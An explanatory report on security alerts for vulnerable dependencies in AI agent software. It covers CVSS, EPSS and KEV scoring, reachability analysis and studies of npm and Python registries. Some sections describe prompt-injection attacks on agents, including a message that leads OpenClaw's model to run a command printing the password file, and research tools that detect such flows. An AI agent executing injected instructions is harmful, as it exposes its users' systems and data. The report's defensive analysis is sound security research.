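# Vulnerability alerts in AI software: how many flagged flaws are reachable, and how teams triage them

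## From a package list to a security alert

A dependency alert is a notice that a piece of software contains a third-party package with a published security flaw. Developers get these alerts from dependency scanners, which compare the names and versions of an application's packages with databases of known flaws. Vendors sell these scanners as software composition analysis tools. They work on any software, including AI agents, in which a language model takes actions, such as searching files or sending email, as well as writing text.

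Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) report in *CAPE* that an agent framework such as LangChain, AutoGPT or CrewAI often depends on hundreds of open-source packages. They scanned 30 open-source projects, including agent applications, and got 6,138 alerts, with between 8 and 719 per project.

Each of those alerts records a match between two lists. The match does not show whether the flawed code ever runs in the application, or whether anyone could exploit it if it did. Researchers' estimates of how many alerts matter vary widely, partly because they define "matter" differently.

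### The packages behind one small agent

In this invented example, a developer builds an agent that reads the invoices a company's suppliers send by email and answers the accounts team's questions about them. The package names and flaws are also made up. The developer writes a manifest, a short file that lists the packages the application needs and the versions it can work with. The manifest has three lines: loomkit, any version from 2.1 up to but not including 3; pagereader, version 1.4 or later; and toolbridge, exactly 0.9.0. These three packages are the application's direct dependencies.

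Each of them has a manifest of its own. The package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, works down through all the manifests and settles on a version for everything it meets. This is what ends up on the machine:

```
invoice-agent
├── loomkit 2.3.1
│   ├── netcall 0.27.0
│   │   └── certlist 2026.2
│   └── formfill 3.0.4
├── pagereader 1.6.2
│   ├── glyphset 4.1.0
│   └── pixelbox 9.5.0
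└── toolbridge 0.9.0
    └── netcall 0.27.0
```

The developer asked for three packages and got eight. The other five are transitive dependencies, packages that other packages brought in. The manifest lists acceptable versions, and many package managers then write a lock file that records the exact version they chose for each of the eight.

Without a lock file, scanners can miss most of a project's packages. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) ran two popular inventory tools, Syft and Trivy, on OpenAI's gym, a widely used Python library for reinforcement learning. Gym's requirements file lists 15 packages, but the tools recognised only the five pinned to an exact version. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools found the same 32 packages.

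A software bill of materials, or SBOM, puts this inventory into a standard machine-readable form that a supplier can hand to a customer. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies say that an SBOM should give each component's name, version and producer, its relationship to other components, and at least one identifier for looking it up in databases. It should also include transitive dependencies at every depth. If a customer reads about a new flaw in a package that is not on the list, they should be able to conclude that it does not affect them.

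Researchers disagree about where the inventory should come from. Zhou and colleagues treat the lock file as the correct record, and with lock files as input, Syft and Trivy agreed perfectly across every project they tested in four languages. Podder and colleagues object that a lock file can differ from what is on the disk. Their running example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent host (the program that runs a language model in a loop, calls tools for it and passes the results back). GitHub's inventory of OpenClaw contained all 23 platform variants of esbuild, a JavaScript build tool. A local installation included only one of them, so the other 22 produced alerts about code that was not there. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a lock file is a better source than a manifest, and an inventory of the installed files is better than either.

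### Matching versions and scoring flaws

When someone reports a security flaw in software, an authorised organisation, often the vendor or the open-source project itself, gives it a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and GitHub's advisory database then record the affected package and versions.

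A scanner compares the package inventory with a vulnerability database. If a database entry lists "glyphset, all versions before 4.2" and the inventory contains glyphset 4.1.0, the scanner raises an alert. Podder and colleagues describe the alert as a triple of CVE, package and version, which leaves out how the application uses the package. The alert can even be wrong about whether the installed package is vulnerable, since maintainers sometimes copy a fix into an old release without changing its version number. Most databases also lack the data to check whether an application uses the vulnerable function. Zhou and colleagues found that advisories outside the Go language seldom name that function in a machine-readable form.

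Suppose the scan of the invoice agent returns three alerts, with the following scores.

| Package | Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | On the KEV list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formfill 3.0.4 | A crafted template runs the attacker's commands | 9.8 | 62% | Yes |
| netcall 0.27.0 | A malformed reply from a proxy server hangs the program | 7.5 | 0.4% | No |
| glyphset 4.1.0 | A crafted font writes a file outside the font folder | 6.5 | 0.2% | No |

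CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Most alerts carry the base score, which covers the flaw's innate characteristics. Organisations can use environmental metrics to adjust the score to their own circumstances, but NVD leaves those blank. When a vendor withholds the details, NVD's analysts assume the worst, so a flaw with no public details can score 10.0.

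Some alerts now arrive with less information. In April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, stopped trying to add severity scores and product lists to every CVE (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency now prioritizes the flaws it considers most critical.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates it daily from about 1,400 signals, including published exploit code and threat reports, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. The fifth version of the model came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* argues that severity alone is a poor guide, because fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean fixing over half of all published flaws. The argument comes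 from the model's builders, who have an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

EPSS figures include a probability and a percentile, which is the share of other flaws with a lower score. The two are easy to confuse, and GitHub (2024) displays both. In a scan of OpenClaw reported by Podder and colleagues, a flaw in vite, another build tool, was at the 80th percentile with a probability of only 2.3%, since most flaws score close to zero. EPSS and CVSS also ranked flaws differently in that scan. The flaw with the highest CVSS score in their sample, 9.8, was at the 66th EPSS percentile, below the vite flaw, which had a CVSS score of 8.2.

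The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. An attempted attack on a decoy system counts as exploitation, but published demonstration code does not. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, the catalogue held about 1,800 entries in early December 2026, which is well under 1% of all CVEs. A listing used to be enough to set a patching deadline for US federal agencies. Since June 2026, it has been one of four factors, alongside the exposure of the system, how far attackers can automate the exploit, and the damage a successful exploit would do (CISA, 2026).

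CVSS base scores, EPSS and KEV all describe a flaw in general. The formfill alert has the same CVSS score of 9.8, EPSS score of 62% and KEV entry in every application that contains formfill 3.0.4. The invoice agent's developer still has to find out whether and how the flaw affects that application.

### Five tests

The least demanding test is presence, or whether the flawed package is on the machine. All three alerts on the invoice agent pass this test, while the 22 alerts on esbuild variants in OpenClaw fail it because those variants are missing.

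The next check is import-level reachability, meaning whether the application loads the package. Loomkit loads formfill only when someone starts its optional web dashboard, which the invoice agent never does. The formfill code sits unused on the disk, so the most alarming of the three alerts fails this check. Zhou and colleagues found a real case in a small Ruby project. A scan produced ten alerts on activesupport, a large general-purpose library, almost all of them about attacks over the web. The project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the modules that contained the flaws.

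Function-level reachability is stricter and requires a chain of calls from the application to the vulnerable function. The invoice agent loads netcall every time it starts, because loomkit uses netcall to contact the language model. But the flaw is in the code that communicates with proxy servers, and no chain of calls from the agent reaches it. Analysts usually look for such chains with a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others.

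The glyphset alert, which has the lowest scores, passes all of these tests because Pagereader hands every font embedded in a PDF to the vulnerable function. The next test is exploitability, which is whether an attacker can trigger the flaw in the application as its owners have configured and deployed it. Here, anyone who knows the accounts team's address can do so by emailing an invoice with a crafted font. If the company accepted invoices only through a closed supplier portal that stripped out embedded fonts, the flaw would not be exploitable, even with the same code.

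The most demanding test is for a realised effect, a security-relevant change that the flaw caused in an actual run. A tester sends the crafted invoice and checks whether a file has changed. If the agent can write to the machine's disk, a file changes. In a container with a read-only disk, the vulnerable function still runs on hostile input, but no file changes.

| Test | formfill | netcall | glyphset |
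|---|---|---|---|
| Package present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package imported | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerable function reachable | No | No | Yes |
| Exploitable as deployed | No | No | Yes |
| Realised effect in a run | No | No | Yes, if the disk is writable |

If a flaw fails an early test, the later ones normally don't need checking, provided the early answer is right. If a colleague switches on loomkit's dashboard next month, formfill becomes live code, and anyone still relying on the old answer has a wrongly cleared finding, which is a dangerous flaw marked harmless. That error does more harm than a false alarm, which is an alert on a flaw that does not affect the application, and it is harder to notice.

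### Why published rates disagree

Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on the test. None of the invoice agent's three alerts is false when judged by whether the package is present, one is false when judged by whether it is imported, and two are false at the function level. On a read-only disk, all three are false when judged by realised effect. A scanner vendor or a researcher could report any of these figures as the false positive rate.

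Zhou and colleagues inspected the source code for 113 alerts in 16 open-source projects and dismissed 104 of them, or 92.0%. Statisticians would call this share a false discovery rate, because a false positive rate divides by the number of harmless cases, flagged or not. The researchers also filtered the same alerts by checking whether the projects used the vulnerable functions that the reports cited, and 42 remained. The rate is therefore 63% or 92%, depending on the check.

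Podder and colleagues count 43.3% of their 6,138 alerts as unreachable, based on an automated search for a path from where an application starts running to the affected code. The two studies also cover different software. Zhou and colleagues inspected Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby projects, several of them small libraries, while Podder and colleagues scanned Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. Even within Podder and colleagues' study, the unreachable share was 27.4% for Python and 53.0% for TypeScript and JavaScript. The gap between 43% and 92% is therefore not evidence that either team made a mistake, and an average of the two would be meaningless.

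### The layers of an agent

The invoice agent's dependency tree covers only part of the software that runs when someone asks it a question. An agent usually has five layers:

- The model-serving engine loads the language model and answers requests to it. A company that rents access to a model over the internet leaves this layer to its supplier.
- The orchestration framework is a library for assembling prompts, memory and tool calls into a working sequence. Loomkit plays this part in the example.
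- The agent host runs the loop. The invoice agent is its own host, while other teams adopt a ready-made one such as OpenClaw.
- Tools carry out the actions. Many of them sit behind MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Toolbridge connects the invoice agent to one that looks up orders.
- Ordinary libraries, such as netcall and glyphset, do the routine work underneath all the others.

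The layers matter for scanning because they often run as separate programs with separate packages. A scan of the invoice agent's lock file covers loomkit, toolbridge and the libraries they depend on. It misses the MCP server's packages, which are listed in a separate lock file, perhaps on another machine that another team maintains. The effect of a flaw also depends on its layer. A bug in the serving engine may expose every user of the model, while one in a font library matters only if someone can supply it with a font.

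Agent software has become a large source of CVEs. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh) posted counts for the first half of 2026 in which OpenClaw had 495, more than Oracle. He credited the project for reporting its flaws. CVE counts reflect reporting habits as well as code quality. In 2024, Linux began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026).

### Alert fatigue

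The number of known flaws to check packages against is growing quickly. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

Updating every package as soon as a fix appears would make most triage unnecessary, but teams often cannot do it. A new version of one package may break another that depends on it, so developers keep packages at versions they know work, including versions with known flaws. Podder and colleagues cite research on npm, the main JavaScript registry, in which the median project took more than four months to update a package after a flaw was disclosed.

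Meanwhile, the alerts pile up and cause alert fatigue, in which people ignore or mishandle warnings because too many prove irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues borrow the idea from patient safety, where it describes clinicians who stop attending to constant warnings. Software teams have another reason to be irritated, because many set their scanners to block a release whenever a high-severity alert appears. For the invoice agent, such a rule would block the release because of formfill and netcall but let glyphset through.

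## How reachability analysis works and what it cannot decide

Reachability analysis sorts alerts by checking whether the application's code contains a chain of calls to the vulnerable function. If it finds none, the team can drop the alert or leave it for later.

Most function-level tools go through the same steps:

1. Resolve the dependency tree, to get the exact version of every package.
2. Map the CVE to the functions that contain the flaw.
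3. Build a call graph of the application and its packages.
4. Choose the entry points, the functions where execution can begin.
5. Search the graph for a path from any entry point to a vulnerable function.
6. Return a verdict, usually with the path if there is one.

### A ten-line example

This is a simplified version of the invoice agent's font handling. The flaw is in `load_font`, a function in the glyphset package.

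```python
 1  import glyphset
 2
 3  def read_text(pdf):
 4      return pdf.text
 5
 6  def read_fonts(pdf):
 7      return glyphset.load_font(pdf.font)
 8
 9  def main(pdf, part):
10      return read_fonts(pdf) if part == "fonts" else read_text(pdf)
```

The lock file lists glyphset 4.1.0, a vulnerable version. The database entry names only the package, so the analyst looks up the commit (the recorded change to the source code) that fixed the flaw in version 4.2 and finds that it changed `load_font`. In the call graph, `main` calls `read_text` and `read_fonts`, and `read_fonts` calls `load_font`. A search from the entry point, `main`, reaches `load_font` in two steps, so the verdict is "reachable".

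Suppose the developer then rewrites line 10, so that colleagues can plug in new readers without editing `main`:

```python
10      return globals()["read_" + part](pdf)
```

When `part` is "fonts", Python joins the two strings, finds the function named `read_fonts` and calls it. But the source no longer contains a direct call to `read_fonts`, so a tool that builds its graph from direct calls draws no edge out of `main`. The tool now reports the flaw as "unreachable", although anyone who can email an invoice can still trigger it.

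### From a CVE to a function

Step 2 is often harder than it was here. Few advisories outside Go name the vulnerable function, so an analyst has to identify it, usually from the fixing commit. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that this commit is often unavailable or incomplete. Even a complete fix may not show which function is vulnerable, because it may change several functions, some of them harmless, or add a check in a function that calls the faulty one. Listing too many functions makes harmless alerts look reachable, while listing too few causes the tool to dismiss real ones.

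Go avoids much of this problem because people enter the vulnerable functions in its database by hand, and its official checker, govulncheck, relies on those records. Chainguard's *Stemming the tide of false positive vulnerabilities* lists two drawbacks of this method, the manual work and the fact that it only covers Go. Where nobody has recorded the vulnerable function, a tool can check little more than whether the application uses the package.

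### Choosing where to start

An application usually starts at one known place, but users of a library can call any function it offers. Analysts of libraries therefore commonly treat every non-private function as an entry point (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026, *When Static Reachability Says No*). Under that rule, the rewritten example gets the right verdict again because `read_fonts` is an entry point, but code that nobody calls also counts as reachable.

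Go's checker starts from the program's main and initialisation functions and from every function that the developer's own packages export. Its documentation includes a small program with three exported functions, A, B and C. A and B reach a vulnerable function through another package, but C doesn't. A team that used only C would still get the alert.

Reachability analysis can miss nearly all of a program if it starts from the wrong entry points. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used the top-level code of each file and any function named `main`, which works for many command-line programs. But fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote machines, declares its entry point in its package metadata, so even a hand-drawn call graph reached only 1 of its 81 functions from the entry points they used. The graphs also left out the starting script of autojump, a tool for moving between folders,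 because its filename lacks the usual .py ending.

Too many starting points also cause problems. Podder and colleagues remove test files before they search, because tests tend to import everything a package offers and would make all of it look reachable. They also remove the edges that only record which package contains which function, because a search could otherwise follow them from one function to every other function in the same package.

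Analyzing an agent requires more entry points. The host offers the language model a set of tools, and the model can request any of them, even if no line of the program calls them directly. A cautious analyst would start a search from each tool.

### Import-level, function-level and constraint-based analysis

GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, offers a simpler check that doesn't need function records. According to GitLab's *Static reachability analysis*, a package is reachable if the application imports it. The result is "Yes", "Not Found" or, if the analysis didn't run, "Not Available". If the application imports a direct dependency, GitLab also marks all of that package's transitive dependencies "Yes".

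GitLab's rule is looser than the import test that formfill failed earlier. The agent imports loomkit, which brings in formfill, so the rule would mark formfill "Yes". It would also mark netcall and glyphset "Yes", clearing none of the three alerts.

The check can also miss packages that are in use, and GitLab warns that a "Not Found" result doesn't guarantee that a package is unused. If a developer installs passlib, a Python password library, with its optional bcrypt component, the check may find passlib but not bcrypt. In Java, it can't identify packages that frameworks such as Spring Boot load while the program runs.

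Small code changes do not easily mislead import-level analysis. The new line 10 would not affect its result, since line 1 still imports glyphset. But it would also return "Yes" if the developer deleted `read_fonts` and forgot to remove the import.

Some products check reachability at a level between imports and functions. DeepSource's *Reachability analysis for Java* (2026) describes a check of whether the application's code can call into the vulnerable package. The check shows developers the call path, which makes the result easier to dispute.

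A correct path through the call graph may still be impossible to follow because of conditions along the way. Suppose the glyphset flaw needs a font name that contains a slash, and a new version of pagereader strips slashes from font names before it calls glyphset. The functions still connect, but no font name can satisfy both conditions. Constraint-based analysis collects such conditions as logical formulas. *RECON* (2026) explains that analysts then pass the formulas to a SAT or SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make them all true or proves that there are none.

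The difficulty is the number of paths, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row produce more than a billion. *Determining the Unreachable* (Feng and Li, 2026) presents ConVReach, a tool for C and C++ that tries to avoid this growth. It extracts the conditions that trigger a flaw, splits them up, tests each one separately and then combines the feasible paths. The result depends heavily on how the tool combines them, because two conditions can each be possible and still contradict each other, as in the slash example.

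Feng and Li tested ConVReach on 53 CVEs and on 347 artificial markers they inserted into open-source projects. In the CVE cases, it identified 59 of 61 reachable flaws and all 23 unreachable ones. In runs limited to 24 hours, it found over 50% more reachable flaws than rival tools in the first six hours and had nearly finished by the twelfth. Wrongly clearing two of 61 reachable flaws is a good result, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves and it had only 23 unreachable cases. Hours of computing are also a lot for a check that a team may want to run on every release.

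### Why every tool gets some answers wrong

A sound analysis never marks a reachable function unreachable, so it never wrongly clears a finding. It can still raise function-level false alarms unless it is also precise, meaning it never marks an unreachable function reachable. No tool can guarantee both soundness and precision for every program and always finish.

No reachability tool can return the right verdict for every program. If a program runs a calculation and then calls `load_font`, the function is reachable only if the calculation ends. A tool that always returned the right verdict could therefore determine, for every calculation, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

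Go code often calls a method through an interface, which can stand for any type that has the right methods. Finding the exact type is undecidable in general, as a maintainer explains on Go's issue tracker, so Go's vulnerability checker has to approximate. One developer wanted alerts about such calls to state that the call "might resolve to" the vulnerable method. Another replied that this would still be a wild guess for the most common interfaces.

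According to Go's documentation, govulncheck treats interface calls conservatively, which can cause false alarms. It also can't follow calls through Go's reflection package, which lets a program look up methods while it runs, so it misses vulnerable code reachable only that way.

Python makes the problem worse because its programs so often look things up at run time. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found that their graphs lacked edges for three common kinds of call: calls to a function or class stored in a variable, calls made when the program enters or leaves a `with` block, and calls that can happen when it reads a property. A missing edge also hides any functions that the program reaches only through that call. When the researchers ran two Python programs, most of the functions that their graph had marked unreachable ran.

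A tool could draw an edge to every function that a lookup might find. In the ten-line example, it would draw edges from `main` to both readers, which gives the right result. In a large program with many such lookups, it would connect almost every function to every other and clear very few alerts. Tool builders mostly accept some missing edges instead, and many practical analyses are unsound by design.

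Some tools compromise by adding a third verdict to "reachable" and "not reachable". DeepSource marks flaws "unknown" if it can't fully analyse the project. Semgrep, a commercial code scanner, can return "undetermined", according to the paper *FIKA* (2026). Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's tool changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the call graph seems incomplete around the vulnerable function, for example if no edge connects it to anything. A third verdict helps as long as the team doesn't treat "unknown" as safe.

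### Native code and separate programs

Many Python packages include compiled libraries written in languages such as C. An ordinary Python call graph stops where Python calls the compiled code. The package list may also omit the library, because maintainers often copy it into their own package (known as vendoring).

About 2% of the 100,000 most popular Python packages do this directly, according to Alexopoulos and colleagues, but they affect 28% of the registry through transitive dependencies. For example, the Python package scppin depends on igraph, a library for analysing networks. Igraph contains a copy of libxml2, a C library with a flaw in its `xmlBuildQName` function. A chain of calls runs from scppin through igraph to that function.

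The chain isn't enough to show that scppin is affected, because the patched copies in Linux distributions contain the same function, often under the same main version number. Python's packaging tools don't change the library's executable code, so the researchers trace each copy to its source by looking up a fingerprint of that code in a database of past Linux packages. If nothing matches, they assume the maintainer compiled the library from its original source, and they read the version from the library itself.

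For the libxml2 flaw, 50 of the 100,000 packages contained a copy of the library. Based on the main version number, 45 of these were vulnerable. Tracing the copies reduced this to 28, and the package's Python code could reach the vulnerable function in only 6.

The researchers then joined Python and native call graphs to study packages that depend on the vulnerable ones. Of 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version, 312 had a path to the vulnerable function, which they describe as a 92% reduction in noise. The match with Zhou and colleagues' 92% is coincidental, and the new figure depends heavily on Pillow, a popular image library. Pillow accounts for 3,424 of the 3,831 packages, and only 104 of those reach the flaw. Of the other 407 packages, 208 do, or about half. For pycurl, a library for web requests, 44 of 56 do.

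Call graphs also end at the edge of a program. In the invoice agent's graph, the path to the order lookup stops at the toolbridge function that sends a request to the MCP server. An analyst can study the server separately and treat each of its tools as an entry point, but must then assume that the agent may call any tool with any input.

### Where the language model breaks the chain

The code shows that the host can run every tool it offers the language model, but even a better call graph can't show whether words in a stranger's email can lead the model to request a particular tool with particular arguments.

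Analysts usually study data flow, meaning where values travel, with taint analysis. They mark data from an untrusted source as tainted, follow it through the program, and report a problem if it reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink. To follow data through a function, a tool must determine which inputs affect the output. It can normally do this by analyzing the function's code, but a call to a language model has no such code to analyze.

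In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use CVE-2026-22175, a flaw in OpenClaw, to illustrate the problem. An attacker sends a message containing a shell command that prints the machine's password file. If the model turns the message into a request to run the command, OpenClaw runs it. An analysis that treats model output as clean misses the attack, while one that treats all model output as tainted reports many flows that never happen.

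Their alternative, PRISM, classifies what a model does with each piece of text that a program inserts into a prompt. The researchers took open-source Python applications, had an agent rebuild the prompts with plausible values, and ran the prompts to get 8,119 pairs of inserted text and model output. They sorted the pairs with 25 labels, which describe how much of the inserted text is preserved and whether the output is ordinary language, structured data, or something executable such as code.

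PRISM uses 25 labels to describe what a model does with a piece of text. Given an invoice, for example, a model might copy the supplier's name word for word, restate the payment terms, summarise the whole document, reduce it to "overdue: yes", or ignore it. Four of the labels mean that the text doesn't come through: Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities and Policy Refusal. PRISM treats a piece of text as cut off from the output only when all of its labels are among these four.

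This rule closes few flows, since all the labels fell within N in only 7.0% of the pairs. Three language models from different companies assigned the labels, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two people also labelled. The models could see one another's answers and revise their own in up to three rounds, which may have inflated the 0.77 score.

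Xu and colleagues then tested whether this helps find dangerous flows, using 353 combinations of inserted text and sink. Reviewers judged 110 of them to be real flows. In the results below, precision is the share of reported flows that are real, recall is the share of real flows that the method reports, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
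| Ask GPT-5.5 | 69.4% | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Ask DeepSeek-v4, the best of four models | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

With GPT-5.5, PRISM missed about 7 real flows and reported about 39 false ones. Recall rose from 39.1% to 93.6%, which seems to come from splitting the task in two. The labels cover what happens inside the prompt, and GPT-5.5 only has to trace the output through ordinary code to the sink. The labels themselves can't have raised recall, because they only remove flows. The comparison doesn't include the split task without the labels, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute.

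The researchers also looked at OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection flaws, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Only six still worked when they tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they credit the models' safety training for stopping the rest. PRISM got all 12 test cases right, six from before the fixes and six from after, but that is a small test. The results also show that a data flow can appear or vanish when a team switches models, even if the code stays the same.

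A bigger concern is that the 8,119 labelled pairs came from plausible values, not from attacks. Text that has no effect on a model's output in ordinary use may change it when an attacker has written the text for that purpose. Xu and colleagues claim soundness only relative to the labels, and a label from a harmless run is weak evidence of what would happen in an attack.

### Graphs built for agents

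Agent frameworks hide other links that an ordinary call graph would need. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email. The developer sets up the handover by adding an item to a list of options, and the framework carries it out, so no line of the program calls one agent from the other.

Their tool, AgentFlow, has rules for 143 such constructs in five Python frameworks and uses them to draw the missing edges. It can't predict whether the model will search, hand over or send an email, so it includes every step the program permits. Among 5,399 open-source agent programs, it found 238 (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. The most common risk, found in 129 programs, was sending data outside.

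Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but the researchers considered the tool it reached harmless. In 13 of these, the tool only read local files. Calling those cases harmless is debatable, since the OpenClaw attack on the password file also only reads a file. If all 25 counted as correct, precision would be 98%.

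They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risks, and found nine missed risks. Most involved custom wrappers or tools that the program attaches at runtime, the same weakness as in the ten-line example. AgentFlow doesn't cover finished products such as OpenClaw, and it doesn't trace what happens inside a tool or the libraries it calls.

AgentSecGraph starts from the sensitive operations instead. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) ran it on 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 places where the code could run a command, change a file, contact a network or do something similar. From each one, the tool traces backwards to see whether input from the agent may influence the operation, and looks for safeguards such as a list of permitted commands. It stops tracing where the code overwrites the input with a fixed value.

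It found evidence of such influence for 41.15% of the operations and possible safeguards for 12.88%. The first figure varied from 84.14% for writing files to 11.28% for calling external tools and 1.87% for controlling a browser. Cui warns against reading these as differences in risk. The analysis is mostly local and can miss connections that run through plugins, remote MCP tools or functions registered at runtime, so a low figure may just reflect missed connections.

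Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 of the repositories in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 did not count as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or the way people use the software. The 22 were not a random sample, so they don't give a rate for agents in general.

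## Measurements across package registries

A package registry is a public collection from which package managers download software, such as npm for JavaScript or Maven Central for Java. Registries record which packages depend on which, so researchers can count the packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on one with a known flaw. To count only those whose code can reach the flawed function, they need call graphs for thousands or even millions of packages, which take a lot of computation to build.

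Pu, Ying and Gu (2026) made such a count for npm in *From Noise to Signal*. They traced 27 CVEs through every package version published before the end of 2024, a total of 34,685,976 versions of 3,267,273 packages.

### Analysing each package once

Pu and colleagues' tool, VulTracer, relies on the fact that nobody can change an npm package version after publication. An analysis of one version therefore stays valid for every application that contains it. The tool works in three steps:

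1. Build a graph of each package version on its own, showing its functions and the calls between them. Calls to other packages end in placeholders.
2. Extract two lists from the graph: the functions the package offers to others, and the functions it uses from others.
3. For a given application, start with the packages at the bottom of the dependency tree and work upwards, matching each package's "uses" list with the "offers" lists of its dependencies.

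The researchers illustrate the third step with an application that calls a function named `parser` in a package called util-lib. Util-lib's `parser` is a function passed on from another package, core-lib. VulTracer follows the lists and draws an edge directly from the application to core-lib.

Reusing the summaries saves a lot of work. In a test on 99 packages with 26,653 dependencies between them, VulTracer had to analyse only 506 package versions. That took 174 minutes, and joining the results took another 42 seconds. Jelly, an existing tool that analyses each project from scratch, ran out of memory on most of the 99 and finished only 37.

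To check accuracy, the researchers ran the test suites of seven open-source projects and recorded which functions called which. VulTracer's graphs contained an average of 84% of the recorded calls within a package. Calls between packages matter most for dependency alerts, and VulTracer's graphs contained 274 of 421 of these, or 65%. Jelly's contained 59%.

VulTracer still filtered alerts well in a small test on 12 applications. The scanner built into npm, npm audit, raised 53 alerts, of which the researchers judged 21 real after checking by hand. VulTracer kept all 21 and only two of the 32 false alarms.

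### Why lodash and debug differ

For each CVE, the researchers first looked at direct dependents, the package versions that name the flawed package in their manifest. They checked whether each one imports the package, whether it calls any of its functions, and whether it calls a vulnerable one. The table shows four of the 27 CVEs.

| Flawed package | Direct dependents | Import it | Call any function | Call a vulnerable function |
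|---|---|---|---|---|
| lodash (CVE-2021-23337) | 396,112 | 66.7% | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| minimatch (CVE-2022-3517) | 38,112 | 75.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| semver (CVE-2022-25883) | 139,257 | 79.8% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| debug (CVE-2017-16137) | 70,297 | 77.0% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Average of all 27 CVEs | | 57.7% | 45.7% | 32.5% |

Lodash is a collection of general-purpose functions, and its dependents call 242 of them. The flaw is in `template`, which builds text from a pattern. `template` ranks 49th by number of calls, with 0.3% of the total, while the three most popular functions account for over 30%. Only 11,574 of the 396,112 dependents call `template`.

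Debug only prints messages that help developers find errors, and the flaw is in the function that prints them. Among dependents that call anything in debug, 98% call the vulnerable function. The result was almost the same for a second CVE in debug, with 75.1% of direct dependents calling the flawed code.

A flaw in a narrow library is therefore much more likely to be reachable at the function level than a flaw in a broad one, even if both have the same severity score. Reachability also depends on where the flaw is in the library. Minimatch, which matches file names against patterns, has seven vulnerable functions that are central to this task, so every dependent that calls the library reaches one of them.

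Many alerts can be ruled out earlier, because the project never imports the flagged package. About a third of lodash's direct dependents, 131,933 package versions, list it in their manifest but never import it. Developers could remove these alerts by deleting that line from the manifest.

The 32.49% average in the last column gives each CVE equal weight, so find-exec, a package with 11 dependents that all call the vulnerable function, counts as much as lodash. In six of the 27 cases, no dependent calls the vulnerable function. Pooling all the dependents in the researchers' table gives about 27%, but lodash makes up more than half of that pool, and the pooled share without it is about 58%. A team could reasonably expect anything from 3% to 72%, depending on which popular JavaScript package it uses.

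The counts also contain a few errors. For two of the less popular packages, the table lists more dependents that call a function than import the package, which is impossible under the researchers' definitions. These counts are too small to affect the main results.

### How reach falls with depth

Pu and colleagues then followed the flaws through longer chains, measuring distance in hops. In the invoice agent, pagereader is one hop from glyphset, and the agent itself is two hops away. A package two hops from a flaw is affected only if it calls a function in the package between them that leads to the vulnerable code. Each extra hop adds another point where this chain of calls can break.

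For the average CVE, 68.28% of the packages that package-level matching flagged had no path to the vulnerable function. The share was 94% for the minimatch flaw in the table and 54% for the debug flaw.

Of the packages actually affected, 96.59% were within four hops of the vulnerability. The longest chain of actual calls had eight hops, while the longest chain of dependencies had 32. For semver, a library that compares version numbers, the average distance was 7.5 hops at the package level and 1.1 at the function level.

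Most packages within four hops of a flaw may still be unaffected, so these results don't show that an alert at that distance is probably real. They also don't justify checking only direct dependencies, since the invoice agent's one real problem, the glyphset flaw, is in a transitive dependency.

Part of the decline with depth may come from VulTracer's own errors. If a graph contains 65% of the calls between packages, and each link in a chain depends on a single call, the tool would find a two-hop chain about 42% of the time and a four-hop chain about 18% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, because one package often calls another in several places. But missing calls always make deep flaws look less reachable than they are, and the researchers describe their count of affected packages as a lower bound.

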